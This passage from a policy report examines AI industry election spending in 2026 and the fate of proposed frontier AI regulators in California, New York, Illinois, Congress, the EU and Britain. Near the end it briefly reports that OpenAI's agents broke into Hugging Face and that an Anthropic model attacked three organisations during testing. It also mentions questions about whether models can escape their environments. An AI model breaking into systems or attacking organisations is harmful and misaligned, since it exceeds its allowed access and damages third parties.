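Leading the Future chose Alex Bores as its main target. Bores, a computer engineer and member of the New York State Assembly, co-wrote the RAISE Act, New York's law on frontier AI. In 2026 he ran for Congress in the Democratic primary for New York's 12th District, in Manhattan. Sataua reports that Leading the Future spent more than $8.1 million against him and Public First spent about $15 million for him. Other estimates of the AI money in the race range from $21.3 million, in Sledge's analysis of the two networks, to $27 million, in *Anthropic and OpenAI waged a $27 million proxy war* (Rogelberg, 2026). Outside groups of all kinds spent more than $40 million, making the race the most expensive House primary of the election cycle.

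The two sides' advertisements were less opposed to each other than their donors were. Advertisements against Bores attacked his supporters, pointing out that a super PAC funded by Sam Bankman-Fried, the cryptocurrency entrepreneur later convicted of fraud, had spent $100,000 to help him in 2022. One included the line "Is that really who should be shaping AI safety for our kids?", which implied that somebody should be making rules. News Times (2026) reported that Public First's side presented the RAISE Act as the reason to vote for Bores, with an advertisement that praised him for putting "real safeguards" on AI. A third super PAC also supported him, and its two largest backers were employees of Anthropic and OpenAI.

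Bores, the legislator Leading the Future most wanted to defeat, lost on 23 June to Micah Lasher, another Democrat. It is hard to know how much the group's money contributed to his defeat. Bores had almost twice as much AI money behind him as against him, so he should have won if money decided the race. Lasher had also campaigned on AI safety and, according to Rogelberg, rebuffed both sides. He may well vote for the kind of rules Leading the Future opposes. Bores said afterwards that the spending "really served to elevate the issue of AI".

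### The November results

After the New York primary, the AI funds became much more cautious. The two networks had spent $50.7 million on primaries, but Sledge calculated in late October that only 5% of their direct spending had gone to contested races in the general election. Campaign-finance observers told Sledge that the funds had noticed how unpopular AI had become. Leading the Future eventually spent about $10 million on the general election, mostly on safe seats, and had just over $20 million left (Stan, 2026, *AI super PACs' biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina*). Over the whole cycle, AI super PACs spent $79 million on 68 House and Senate seats.

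The table shows some of the competitive races that Sataua examined. Think Big and American Mission belong to Leading the Future, and Defending Our Values belongs to Public First. Building the Future is a super PAC that supports data centres.

| Race | Fund | Candidate it supported | Spending | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| South Carolina, Senate | American Mission and Building the Future | Darline Graham (Republican) | $4.8 million | Lost |
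| Montana, 1st District | American Mission | Aaron Flint (Republican) | $0.59 million | Lost |
| Florida, 25th District | Think Big | Jared Moskowitz (Democrat) | $0.26 million | Won |
| Florida, 25th District | Defending Our Values | Scott Singer (Republican) | $0.86 million | Lost |
| Nebraska, Senate | Defending Our Values | Pete Ricketts (Republican) | $0.27 million | Won |

Funds on Leading the Future's side put about $5.7 million into three of these races, and 95% of it supported losing candidates. Public First did little better, with about three-quarters of its money in these races supporting a losing candidate. According to *Crypto and AI's $250 million election goes sideways* (White, 2026), the side backed by AI or cryptocurrency funds had lost nine of the 12 competitive races with a result by the following morning. Much of that money came from cryptocurrency funds, which spent $64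 million opposing Sherrod Brown's successful bid to return to the Senate.

In South Carolina the industry's support may have hurt its candidate, Graham. Her Democratic opponent, Annie Andrews, called her "Data Center Darline" and won by more than four percentage points. On the same day voters rejected data centres in 40 of 41 local ballot measures, according to Stan. But people often object to data centres because of electricity bills, water or noise, and may have no opinion about whether a regulator should test frontier models.

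### What the results can and cannot establish

The losses are weak evidence that the money had no effect, because Democrats won control of both houses of Congress and most of the losing candidates in the closest races were Republicans who might have lost anyway. *How AI Backlash Shaped the 2026 Midterms* (Chow, 2026) credits opposition to data centres with helping Democrats in important races, but a national swing has many causes. Measuring the effect of the spending would require knowing how the same candidates would have done without it.

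Research on earlier elections suggests that the effect was probably small. In *The Minimal Persuasive Effects of Campaign Contact in General Elections* (2018), Kalla and Broockman combined 49 field experiments and estimated that campaign contact has, on average, no effect on which candidate people choose in a general election. Most voters already know which party they prefer. Persuasion works better in primaries, where the candidates share a party and voters know less about them. It therefore made sense for the AI funds to spend most of their money on primaries, and the Bores race is a better test of their power than the losses in November.

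The wins are no more informative. A fund that supports a safe candidate does not change who sits in Congress, but it may still gain access. The new member knows who helped, and Kalla and Broockman's first experiment suggests that donors get meetings more easily. The effect may be weaker for super PACs, because their money does not go directly to the candidate.

A threat can also work without any spending. Suppose a legislator who sponsors a strict AI bill has a one-in-five chance of facing a campaign like the one against Bores, and such a campaign would cut the chance of re-election from 90% to 80%. Sponsoring the bill then lowers the legislator's overall chance of re-election by two percentage points. A legislator who cares strongly about AI would accept that, but one with only a mild interest might choose another subject. Because the fund spends nothing when a bill is never introduced,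 its spending reports would show only the cases in which the threat had failed. Low spending in the autumn could mean either that the fund had given up or that it had already deterred enough legislators.

The threat may not be very strong. By July, Leading the Future had spent about $8 million against candidates, almost all of it against Bores, so it had carried out the threat on a large scale only once. Legislators could also see that Public First spent $15 million defending him. Illinois later required outside audits of frontier developers even though the industry's funds were already active. According to Stan, Sam Altman said in October that AI money in politics was clearly not working. White argues that the defeats of 2026 have weakened Fairshake too, because much of its leverage came from legislators' fear of it.

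Even so, the funds may be worth the money to their donors. In the earlier worked example, a 60-day review costs one developer $2 billion in profit. The campaign against Bores cost $8.1 million, about 0.4% of that. A donor with the full $2 billion at stake would break even if the campaign reduced the chance of a mandatory review by about 0.4 percentage points, though no one could tell from an election result whether it had.

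## What happened to American bills that would have created a regulator?

California, New York and Illinois have enacted laws on frontier AI since 2025, but Congress has not. Only New York's law sets up an office to oversee developers, and none of the three lets an agency block a model's release. Successive drafts of a bill are better evidence of companies' influence than election results, because they show which powers were removed, when, and sometimes at whose request.

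### California's Frontier Model Division

California State Senator Scott Wiener introduced SB 1047 in February 2024. The bill covered models that took more than 10²⁶ calculations and $100 million of computing power to train. An early draft placed a new office, the Frontier Model Division, in the state's Department of Technology, according to the Senate Judiciary Committee. In June, a State Assembly committee proposed putting the division under a new Board of Frontier Models.

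Under the 3 July version of the California Legislature's *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence Models Act* (2024), developers would send the division their safety plans, a yearly certificate of compliance signed under penalty of perjury, and a report of any safety incident within 72 hours. The division would publish guidance, advise the attorney general on possible violations and update the computing threshold each year. It could charge fees to cover the reasonable cost of its work, but could spend the money only with the legislature's approval. The governor would choose three of the board's five members, from the open-source community, the AI industry and academia, and legislative leaders would choose the other two.

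The division would have lacked most of a regulator's powers. It could not inspect a company, fine it or stop a release. The bill forbade developers to release a model that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm, such as mass casualties, but the attorney general would have had to sue to enforce this. A judge could order a shutdown only if the model had already caused harm or posed an imminent threat. For a first violation, fines could reach 10% of the cost of the computing power used to train the model, and for later ones 30%. If that computing power cost $100 million, the maximum fines would have been $10 million and $30 million.

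An earlier draft would have required developers, from 2028, to get a certificate from an accredited private auditor before releasing a model. The July text replaced the certificate with a yearly audit that would not delay any release.

On 23 July Anthropic (2024) asked the Assembly's Appropriations Committee to eliminate the division. It argued that AI safety was too new a field for officials to prescribe standards, that the division would have no experience of building frontier models, and that its "very wide latitude" could harm start-ups as well as large developers. Anthropic instead wanted companies to write and publish their own safety plans, and to face liability if a poor plan contributed to a catastrophe.

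Wiener amended the bill on 15 August. The table compares some of Anthropic's requests with the result.

| What Anthropic asked for | What the amended bill did |
|---|---|
| Eliminate the Frontier Model Division | Eliminated it and gave its main duties to an existing agency |
| Penalise companies before any harm only in narrow cases | Limited fines on developers mostly to violations that caused harm or an imminent threat |
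| Remove the penalty of perjury | Removed it |
| Exempt anyone who spends less than $10 million modifying a model, or less than 10% of its original cost if that is more | Exempted anyone who spends less than $10 million |
| Drop a rule on uniform pricing | Dropped it |
| Drop identity checks on large cloud-computing customers | Kept them |
| Allow 15 days to report an incident | Kept the limit of 72 hours |

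The evidence that companies caused these changes is unusually good. Silicon Republic's *California amends AI safety bill after Anthropic suggestions* quotes Wiener saying he had accepted "a number of very reasonable amendments" and addressed the core concerns of Anthropic and many others in the industry. *SB 1047 August 15 Author Amendments Overview*, which Calvin wrote for one of the bill's sponsors, says the division was removed because stakeholders worried about "excessive institutional overhead". Many other opponents also wanted the division removed, so the $10 million figure is a more specific sign of Anthropic's influence.

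The companies' objections are a better explanation than the state's finances. California was closing a budget gap of about $47 billion that summer, and the Appropriations Committee's job is to examine what bills cost, but the division could have charged fees to cover its costs.

Some of the amendments made the bill stricter. The final text, which the California Legislature sent to the governor, moved the start of yearly audits from 2028 to 2026 and required the Government Operations Agency to write binding rules for auditors. The board, which had to approve the agency's rules, grew from five members to nine, with seats for experts in weapons, cybersecurity and AI safety. No member could have a financial interest in a company the board regulated. But the governor would appoint five of the nine and could dismiss those five at will. The amendments also removed the division and, with it, the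 power to charge fees.

On 21 August Anthropic (2024) told Governor Gavin Newsom that the bill's benefits now "likely outweigh its costs", though the company was not certain. Elon Musk backed the bill, Fortune (2024) reported. OpenAI opposed it, as did former US House speaker Nancy Pelosi and several other Democrats in Congress. The Assembly passed the bill by 48 votes to 16 and the state Senate by 30 to 9, according to Bustamante.

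### The veto

In *SB 1047 Veto Message*, Newsom (2024) objected that the bill ignored whether a system worked in a high-risk setting or used sensitive data, but he did not criticise the board. He warned that small models could also be dangerous, and he wanted rules based on evidence about what AI systems could do. He noted that California is home to 32 of the world's 50 leading AI companies.

Newsom may have vetoed the bill for the reasons he gave. Industry pressure is another possible explanation, since Gluck (2024) wrote in *California Gov. Gavin Newsom Vetoes High-Profile AI Bill* that the veto came amid "staunch resistance" from Silicon Valley. Senior Democrats' opposition to the bill may also have made a veto politically easier. Doubts about whether a state may regulate matters of national security explain little, because Newsom considered that argument and rejected it.

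A year after the veto, Newsom signed SB 53, which has the same computing threshold and reserves its main duties for large companies. This casts some doubt on his complaint that SB 1047 overlooked small models. He seems to have objected more to what the bill required than to which companies it covered. His complaint may still have been honest, because a badly chosen threshold does less damage in a law that mainly requires companies to publish information.

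### The agency that SB 53 never proposed

After vetoing SB 1047, Newsom set up a group of experts, and Wiener based SB 53 partly on its report. This time Wiener did not propose a new agency. The largest effect of SB 1047's failure may have been to discourage him from proposing one, before anyone could lobby against a draft of SB 53.

The 2025 bill at first contained two provisions that could have led to closer supervision. Large developers would have needed independent audits from 2030, and the attorney general could have used regulations to change which developers the law covered. Amendments had removed both provisions by 5 September, according to an analysis for the California Legislature (2025). The amendments also cut the maximum fine from $10 million to $1 million and raised the revenue threshold from $100 million to $500 million. Companies would now send the state confidential assessments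 of models they used only internally, instead of publishing them as an earlier version had required.

In August, Wiener was negotiating with the bill's opponents in the technology industry, according to Bloomberg Government's *California Lawmakers Hope AI Bill Can Pass Muster With Newsom* (2025). The governor's office also took part in the talks. Wiener said at a hearing on 11 September that the amendments followed work with "stakeholders including the administration", according to CalMatters' transcript, *Assembly Standing Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection* (2025). Adam Billen of Encode AI, one of the bill's sponsors, gave the same account. Bloomberg Law's *Newsom Signs First-in-US AI Safety Disclosure Requirements* (2025) reported that Wiener had tailored the measure to win Newsom's support.

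The governor's veto power therefore explains the changes at least as well as the companies' opposition does. He had vetoed one bill and could veto another. Companies may have persuaded him in private, but the public record doesn't show whether they did.

The California Chamber of Commerce, TechNet and the Computer & Communications Industry Association still opposed the amended bill. They wanted companies to have at least 60 days to correct a violation before facing a penalty. They also criticised the revenue threshold, arguing that small companies can build dangerous models, so raising it was not a concession to the associations. Newsom's experts had also cautioned against thresholds of this kind.

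Cost and legal risk may also have played a part. An earlier analysis for the California Legislature put the bill's cost to the state's Justice Department at a few million dollars a year. After the amendments, the estimate for enforcement was at least a few hundred thousand. In September 2024 a federal appeals court ruled that California probably could not force social media companies to report on how they moderate certain kinds of speech. That ruling gave the drafters a reason to be careful about compulsory publication, though nobody at the hearing mentioned it.

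Anthropic endorsed SB 53 on 8 September, three days after the amendments, and KQED reported that it was the first large AI company to do so. Its letter said that the bill would formalise practices that it and many other developers already followed. The bill gave companies 15 days to report most incidents, the period Anthropic had requested unsuccessfully a year earlier.

Governor Newsom approved the California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025) on 29 September, and it took effect in January 2026. It splits supervision of developers among three existing agencies. The Office of the Governor of California (2025) explains that the Office of Emergency Services receives incident reports, the attorney general can sue for penalties, and the Department of Technology recommends updates to the law each year. The state's general budget pays for this work. None of the three can order a company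 to delay or withdraw a model.

### New York adds an office

New York's legislature passed the RAISE Act in June 2025. That version prohibited developers from releasing a model that would create an unreasonable risk of critical harm. It allowed fines of up to $10 million for a first violation and $30 million for later ones. Governor Kathy Hochul signed it in December, on the understanding that legislators would amend it early in 2026. The amendments removed the prohibition and cut the maximum fines to $1 million and $3 million.

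The same negotiations created an office that was not in the legislature's version. It is part of New York's Department of Financial Services, which already supervises banks and insurers. The office will receive developers' disclosures and incident reports, make rules and publish a yearly report. It can charge large developers for its costs, but it cannot block a release. The governor appoints the department's head with the state Senate's consent. The amended law is not yet in force.

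There is less evidence about who caused these changes than there is for California. Hochul clearly had influence, because the bill needed her signature. Technology companies and investors had lobbied against the stricter version, but she also had her own reason to copy California, since matching laws weaken the complaint about a patchwork of state rules. President Trump had signed an order against state AI laws about a week before she acted, which made an unusual law riskier to defend. OpenAI and Anthropic both expressed support for the law when she signed it, but repeated that they wanted a federal one.

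### Illinois requires audits

Illinois went further on audits. Governor JB Pritzker signed SB 315 on 6 July 2026, making Illinois the third state with such a law (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law*, 2026). Each large frontier developer must hire an independent auditor every year, starting on 1 January 2028 or 90 days after the law first covers the company, whichever is later. The law sets detailed requirements on auditors' competence, conflicts of interest and the publication of reports (Davis Wright Tremaine, *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law*, 2026). The auditors check whether a company has kept to its own safety plan (NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights, *Show Your Work*, 2026), so a company with an undemanding plan could pass easily.

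The law creates no new agency. Developers must report serious incidents to the attorney general and the state's emergency management agency. Only the attorney general can enforce the law, with fines of up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones, according to Latham & Watkins (2026). At its third-quarter pace, Anthropic takes in $3 million in about 24 minutes. The states have leverage beyond these fines, because few developers could afford to leave all three. Lawmakers estimate that the three states make up about 40% of the American AI market, Dougherty (2026) reported.

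OpenAI and Anthropic publicly supported SB 315, while trade groups criticised its liability provisions and its possible effects on open-source work, according to Particle News. The Illinois House passed the bill unanimously in late May (Varona, 2026, *Illinois Nears Frontier AI Safety Law With Audit Mandate*). Within two weeks, both companies had published federal plans that included outside audits. Their support may have made it easier to pass an audit requirement that California had dropped nine months earlier. It doesn't show that they would accept an auditor chosen by the state, because the Illinois law lets each developer hire its own.

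### California registers auditors

California now supervises AI auditors but has no law that makes frontier developers hire one. Governor Newsom signed two bills on AI auditing in September 2026. According to CIO Dive, AB 1405 creates a state register of AI auditors with standards for their independence, and SB 813 sets up a framework for judging how they assess AI systems. A 2025 draft of AB 1405 included a special fund through which auditors' enrolment fees could help pay for the register.

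The original 2025 version of California's SB 813 would have let private bodies certify AI models and given developers of certified models a defence against some lawsuits. Legislators had dropped that protection by July 2026. The version that the State Assembly considered that month instead proposed a commission to write standards for audits and the grounds for suspending an auditor.

That commission would have seven members serving four-year terms. The governor would appoint five: two from businesses that develop or use AI, one academic, one representative of civil society, and one representative of workers. The attorney general and the president of the state's accountancy board would hold the other two seats. The commission could not inspect a developer or block a model, and breaking one of its standards would not by itself make a company liable. It could still become important if California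 later required audits, because the people and standards would already be in place.

Governor Gavin Newsom signed SB 813, which several AI safety groups supported and technology trade associations opposed. Its author, Senator Jerry McNerney, said in his office's *Newsom Signs McNerney’s Landmark Bill to Assess Artificial Intelligence Safety Risks* that California was acting because Washington was "unable or unwilling" to.

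The table summarises the state measures and rates the evidence that a request from companies caused each change.

| What a draft proposed | What survived | Who wanted the change | Evidence that companies caused it |
|---|---|---|---|
| SB 1047: a Frontier Model Division that could charge fees | A board and an existing agency, with no fees | Anthropic and others in the industry | Strong: the amendments match a letter in several details, and the bill's author acknowledged the requests |
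| SB 1047: a nine-member board and binding rules for auditors | Nothing, after the veto | OpenAI, much of Silicon Valley and some Democrats in Congress | Weak: the governor gave other reasons |
| SB 53: audits from 2030 and rule-making by the attorney general | Yearly recommendations from the Department of Technology | The governor's office and other parties to the talks | Moderate: companies took part in the talks, but so did a governor who could veto the bill |
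| RAISE Act: a ban on releasing unreasonably risky models | Disclosure duties and a new state office | The governor, and companies opposed to the stricter bill | Weak: she had her own reasons to match California |
| SB 315: yearly outside audits | The audits | Trade groups, which criticised the bill | None for the audits, which became law |
| SB 813: legal protection for certified developers | Standards for auditors, without the protection | Not known | None: companies had reason to want the protection |

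### Attempts in Washington to stop state laws

Many of the companies and investors that opposed state bills also asked Congress to override them. In May 2025 the US House of Representatives passed a budget bill that would have barred states from enforcing most AI laws for ten years. The Senate's version tied the ban to federal broadband money. Neither version created a national regulator to replace state enforcement. Dario Amodei publicly opposed the ten-year ban.

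On 1 July 2025 the Senate removed the clause by 99 votes to one. The margin overstates how many senators opposed it. Marsha Blackburn, a Republican senator from Tennessee, had negotiated a shorter ban with Ted Cruz, the clause's main supporter in the Senate, but then abandoned the deal. Once it was clear that the clause would fail, Cruz voted to remove it too. Still, support from large companies and the White House was not enough to save it. Forty state attorneys general and many Republican governors had objected, wanting to protect their own powers and their laws on child safety and faked voices.

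In September 2025, Axios' *Newsom signs major California AI bill* reported that the administration was still seeking a pause on state AI laws. On 11 December 2025, Trump signed an executive order directing the Justice Department to set up a task force to challenge state AI laws in court, and the Commerce Department to list the laws it considered most burdensome. The order also threatened to withhold some broadband money from states with such laws, and called for a draft federal law that would override them.

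An executive order cannot undo a state law; that takes an act of Congress or a court ruling. Hochul signed the RAISE Act about a week later and Illinois enacted SB 315 the following summer, so the order did not stop the largest states from legislating. It may have made them more cautious, and it gave companies another argument in negotiations.

### The FRONTIER Act and other federal proposals

On 4 June 2026 two House members, Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, offered a more balanced bargain in a draft of nearly 270 pages called the Great American Artificial Intelligence Act. PYMNTS's *Draft AI Legislation Seeks to Plot a Path Around Political Opposition* (2026) reports that the draft would have written a Center for AI Standards and Innovation into law within the Commerce Department. The centre would have developed voluntary guidelines and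 licensed private auditors to examine frontier developers. The draft would also have overridden state laws on the development of AI models, but only for three years.

On 23 July they introduced a narrower bill, the FRONTIER Act (H.R. 9925), with three sponsors from each party. According to *The FRONTIER Act Explained* (Restrepo, 2026), an under secretary of commerce would set minimum requirements for developers' safety plans, license their auditors and evaluate incident reports. The law would cover models trained with more than 10²⁶ calculations, the same threshold as in SB 1047, and only the largest developers would need auditors. State attorneys general could request the incident reports.

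The under secretary would be closer to a regulator than California's Frontier Model Division, with much broader power to make binding rules. But the licences would go to auditors, and companies would not need one to release a model. The under secretary would also work for the president, without the protection from presidential control that an independent commission has.

The bill went to two House committees, Energy and Commerce and Science, Space, and Technology, and had not become law by early December. That delay is poor evidence that companies blocked it, because only a few per cent of bills in Congress become law and this one was introduced shortly before the summer recess and an election campaign. Four of its six sponsors sit on the Energy and Commerce Committee, which gives it a better chance than most bills.

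Two senators want an agency with more authority. John Thune, the Republican majority leader, has proposed an office that could block a model's release. Bernie Sanders, an independent from Vermont, wants a pause in AI development until a new cabinet department exists. Gadinis (2026) describes both plans in the opinion article *Trump just explained why an AI agency cannot work. He is right*, and argues against them because the president could dismiss the officials in charge. Thune's plan is the more surprising because it comes from a Republican leader and includes a power that no draft of SB 1047 gave California's proposed agency.

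Neither plan has become law. The current Congress ends on 3 January 2027, and any bill it has not passed will lapse, so the sponsors of the FRONTIER Act would have to introduce it again. Democrats will then control both houses, but Trump could veto whatever they pass. In September he wrote that the only guardrail AI needs is "a STRONG AND SMART (High IQ!) PRESIDENT". Overriding a veto would take two-thirds of the votes in each house.

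## What happened to plans for a regulator in the European Union and Britain?

The EU and Britain both set out to regulate frontier developers by law, but only the EU has done it. Britain's government promised a law in 2024 and now argues against one. Companies lobbied in both places, and the US government pressured both.

### How the EU came to have an AI Office

The European Commission's first draft of the AI Act, in April 2021, regulated uses of AI such as hiring and policing. After ChatGPT appeared in late 2022, the European Parliament decided that the law should also cover the underlying models. Its June 2023 position called for an AI Office as an independent EU body, though the Office would mostly coordinate national authorities.

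In 2022 OpenAI sent EU officials a paper in which the company argued that GPT-3 was not in itself a high-risk system, as Time's Billy Perrigo revealed in *OpenAI Lobbied the E.U. to Water Down AI Regulation* (2023). In May 2023 Sam Altman said that OpenAI might stop operating in Europe if it could not comply with the EU's AI Act, but two days later he said it had no plans to leave.

The more serious challenge came from European companies and their governments. In November 2023 France, Germany and Italy proposed replacing binding rules on general-purpose models with codes of conduct that would at first carry no penalties. Mistral, a French developer advised by the former French digital minister Cédric O, had argued that the law should regulate uses of AI rather than the models themselves. Aleph Alpha, a German developer, had also lobbied. But the governments may not have needed much persuading,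 because they also wanted a European competitor to the American companies.

Parliament held out, and the negotiators reached a deal on 8 December 2023. Developers of general-purpose models must document them and have a policy on copyright. Developers of the most capable models must also assess and reduce serious risks, report serious incidents and protect their models from theft. The law presumes that any model trained with more than 10²⁵ calculations belongs to this group. It also keeps a weaker form of the three governments' idea by letting companies follow an official code of practice to show that they comply.

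Parliament wanted an independent office, but the deal gave the enforcement powers to the Commission, which then created the AI Office inside one of its own departments. The Commission gained power from this arrangement, so its own interests could explain the outcome without any influence from companies.

Companies also had a long time to prepare. The duties on models began in August 2025, but the Commission could not investigate or fine anyone for breaking them until a year later, according to Tech Policy Press. Fines can now reach €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher, according to WSGR Data Advisor (2026), a law firm's website. McNeil (2026) reported in *Brussels responds to explosion of AI risks with a new team* that the Office gained 38 staff as enforcement began. In August 2026, the Office sent its first requests for information to more than 30 companies in the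 United States, Europe and Asia, according to Borak (2026) in *AI companies get information requests from EU on safety, transparency measures*.

### The code of practice and Meta's refusal

The Act describes developers' duties in general terms, and the code of practice turns them into specific steps. Independent experts drafted the code over about ten months, with comments from around 1,000 participants, and the Commission published it on 10 July 2025. It has chapters on transparency, copyright, and safety and security, the last of which applies only to the most capable models.

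Corporate Europe Observatory, which campaigns against corporate influence in Brussels, and its German counterpart LobbyControl argued in *Coded for privileged access* (2025) that model developers had better access to the drafters than other participants did, including workshops of their own. The drafters had good reason to consult the companies that would have to carry out the code's measures, but some changes reduced those companies' duties. The third draft, for example, moved large-scale discrimination from the list of risks that every developer of a highly capable model had to assess to a list of optional ones. The US government also objected to the code in a letter to the Commission in April 2025.

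Meta refused to sign the final version of the code, which is voluntary, but it must still comply with the Act. Companies that sign can show that they comply by following the code. Those that don't must show it another way and can expect more questions from the AI Office. In return, Meta kept the freedom to argue about what the law requires.

Elon Musk's xAI signed only the code's safety chapter and said its copyright rules were harmful to innovation. A company may therefore object to the code without objecting to its safety rules.

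### What the Digital Omnibus delayed

In July 2025 more than 40 European chief executives, including those of Airbus, ASML and Mistral, asked the European Commission to "stop the clock" on the AI Act for two years. They wanted the pause to cover general-purpose models as well as high-risk uses. A Commission spokesman replied that there would be no pause and no grace period. But four months later the Commission proposed a delay as part of the Digital Omnibus, a package of amendments to EU digital laws.

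The part of the package that amends the AI Act took effect on 27 July 2026, according to The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026). It postponed the duties for high-risk systems but did not change those for frontier models.

| Duty or power | Original start | Start after the Omnibus | Does it apply to frontier developers? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Documentation and copyright policy for general-purpose models | 2 August 2025 | Unchanged | Yes |
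| Risk assessment, incident reports and security for the most capable models | 2 August 2025 | Unchanged | Yes |
| The Commission's power to investigate and fine model developers | 2 August 2026 | Unchanged | Yes |
| Rules for high-risk uses, such as hiring and credit scoring | 2 August 2026 | 2 December 2027 | Only if they supply a system for such a use |
| Rules for AI in regulated products, such as medical devices | 2 August 2027 | 2 August 2028 | Only if they supply such a system |

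The Omnibus also gave companies a few extra months to add machine-readable marks to the output of generative AI systems already on the market. The delay affects chatbots built on frontier models, but marking their output has nothing to do with whether the models are dangerous. However, the Omnibus also expanded the AI Office's responsibilities by putting it in charge of many of the systems that a company builds on its own general-purpose model.

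Industry pressure only partly explains the delay. The Commission's proposal, available from the Council of the EU, promised guidance that would help companies comply and "address the concerns raised by stakeholders". But the European standards bodies were also late with the technical standards that companies needed to comply with the high-risk rules. Without a delay, the rules would have applied before those standards were ready.

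The chief executives' letter asked for a pause on both sets of rules, but they got one only for the high-risk rules, where the missing standards supported their case. Politics probably mattered too. Every national government has reason to listen to the thousands of European banks, employers and manufacturers that the high-risk rules affect, whereas the frontier rules mostly affect a few American companies and Mistral.

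### What the lobbying figures show

Companies that lobby EU institutions declare their yearly spending in the EU's Transparency Register. Corporate Europe Observatory and LobbyControl added up the entries in October 2025 and found that 733 technology companies and associations were spending €151 million a year, up from €113 million in 2023. Meta declared the most, about €10 million, which is roughly half of what it spent on federal lobbying in the United States in 2024.

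Both groups campaign for stricter limits on lobbying, but their totals come from the companies' own declarations, which anyone can check. The bigger problem is that the totals cover all digital laws, including competition and online content laws, so they do not show how much companies spent lobbying on the AI Act.

In *Byte by byte* (2023), Corporate Europe Observatory counted 97 meetings about AI between senior Commission officials and outside groups in 2023, of which 84 were with companies or trade associations. Industry therefore had most of this access in the year of the decisive negotiations. The count doesn't measure what the access achieved, and the EU still adopted binding rules on general-purpose models that December.

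### The first test of the AI Office's powers

Bloomberg reported on 4 December 2026 that the European Commission was preparing formal investigations of OpenAI and Anthropic. They could open that month or slip to January, according to *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* (Stanciuc, 2026). The investigations would concern incidents that summer, when OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face and an Anthropic model attacked three organisations during testing. A spokesperson said only that the Commission had sent requests for information and was assessing the replies.

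According to Constantin (2026), in *‘AI must remain under human direction’*, the AI Office made formal requests after deciding that the documents both companies had volunteered were not enough. It has asked leading developers about security, including whether they run models in environments the models cannot escape, about outside evaluation, and about how they monitor use. The Commission also wanted to know whether the breaches had affected any organisations based in the EU.

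The main legal question is whether the Act applies to testing. It exempts research, testing and development work on a model before it goes on sale, and some lawyers argue that this puts both incidents outside the Commission's authority. But the Act also requires developers of the most capable models to assess risks that may arise from a model's development. If the exemption covered everything that happens before release, the word "development" in that duty would have little meaning. The companies' case would also be weaker if any of the models involved had already been on sale.

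The Commission could also have difficulty fining the two companies for the breaches. Both disclosed them in July, before the power to fine took effect on 2 August, and could argue that it does not cover earlier conduct. That argwould not protect a company that gave false or incomplete answers to the requests sent in October, so the Commission might find it easier to penalise such answers than the breaches themselves.

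An investigation would also test the Commission's willingness to confront Washington. The Next Web reported that President Trump threatened the EU with "substantial" tariffs after it fined Google $1 billion in July under a different law. If the Commission drops the cases, outsiders will find it hard to tell whether it did so on legal grounds or because of the threat.

The Commission's power to demand access to AI models may already have changed how companies behave. The EU spent months trying to get access to Anthropic's Mythos model, and officials planned a trip to San Francisco in late May to ask about it, according to Bloomberg's *EU Braces for Talks With Anthropic on Access to Mythos AI Model* (2026). Anthropic agreed to share the model in June, less than two months before the Commission could have demanded access. The approaching deadline may have influenced the decision, although Anthropic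 was also talking to several governments about Mythos at the time.

### Britain's missing bill

Labour's manifesto for the 2024 election promised "binding regulation on the handful of companies developing the most powerful AI models". The new government made a similar commitment that July in the King's Speech, which sets out a government's planned laws. It has not introduced such a bill, according to *AI safety*, a House of Commons Library briefing (Rough, 2026). The Crime and Policing Act 2026 did give ministers powers to make regulations on AI safety, mainly to deal with illegal AI-generated content, but they had not used them by October.

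In November 2024 Peter Kyle, then Britain's technology secretary, said he would legislate within a year. The bill was to make companies' voluntary testing agreements binding and give the British testing institute more independence. But the consultation that was meant to come first slipped into 2025. A witness to a parliamentary inquiry expected a very narrow bill, because the government had described its scope as "tomorrow's models, not today's".

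The explanations for the delay then changed several times. In February 2025 The Guardian reported that ministers were holding the bill back for fear of making Britain less attractive to AI companies (*UK delays plans to regulate AI as ministers seek to align with Trump administration*). By June they were planning a broader bill that would also cover copyright, after musicians, authors and their allies in the House of Lords had fought the government over the use of creative work to train AI. Adding copyright made the bill harder to finish, because it tied a fairly narrow safety measure to one of the most bitter disputes in British technology policy. In a debate that December, a minister said the government aimed to "balance growth and safety" (Parallel Parliament, 2025).

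Andy Burnham, who became prime minister in 2026, abolished the technology department. In September ministers admitted that no department was yet responsible for parts of its work, according to *Government admits Burnham's Whitehall shake-up leaves tech policy in limbo* (Koopman, 2026). The bill had been delayed for two years before the reorganisation, which left no department clearly responsible for it.

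That autumn Kanishka Narayan, the AI minister, gave a new reason for not wanting to "do a bill for the sake of doing a bill". He said that Britain lacked the energy and data centres to build superintelligence, and that its copyright law already made it illegal to develop a frontier language model there (Breese, 2026, *UK wants to lead the world on frontier AI safety*). Breese quotes John Buyers, a lawyer at the firm CMS, as saying that Narayan was overstating the law. A developer may train on material that it owns or has licensed. The promised bill was also meant to protect British users, and a rule against training in Britain would not do that, because they mostly rely on models that companies train abroad.

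There is little public evidence that companies caused the delay, partly because British law requires little disclosure of lobbying. Britain's register of lobbyists covers consultants who lobby for clients, but not a company's own staff, and it does not record spending. Ministers publish lists of their meetings with only a few words about each. They have not published a bill, so there are no successive drafts to compare, unlike in California.

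Anthropic's recent hiring of Matt Clifford, a former AI adviser to the prime minister, raised concerns about access. He took a global lobbying role at the company while staying on as chair of ARIA, a public agency that funds research. Chi Onwurah, who chairs the Commons science committee, called this "a clear conflict of interest" in *AI safety and ARIA governance* (House of Commons, 2026), a letter to Narayan. The bill had been stalled for well over a year by then, so the appointment cannot explain the original delay.

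### Parliament's demands and the government's answer

Two parliamentary committees asked for legislation that autumn. In September the Joint Committee on Human Rights published *Human Rights and the Regulation of AI* (2026), which called for a wide-ranging AI bill and an independent regulator to enforce it. OpenAI endorsed the call for a legal framework, according to *Nowhere in the world, including the UK*, an opinion article in TechRadar. This endorsement makes it harder to blame the lack of a bill on united industry opposition, though a company can support a framework and still oppose the powers in it.

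In October the Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee questioned former employees of OpenAI and Anthropic who had left over safety concerns. It then put their evidence to representatives of OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta and Google DeepMind, according to its announcement, *House of Commons Committee opens major new inquiry into AI security risks* (2026).

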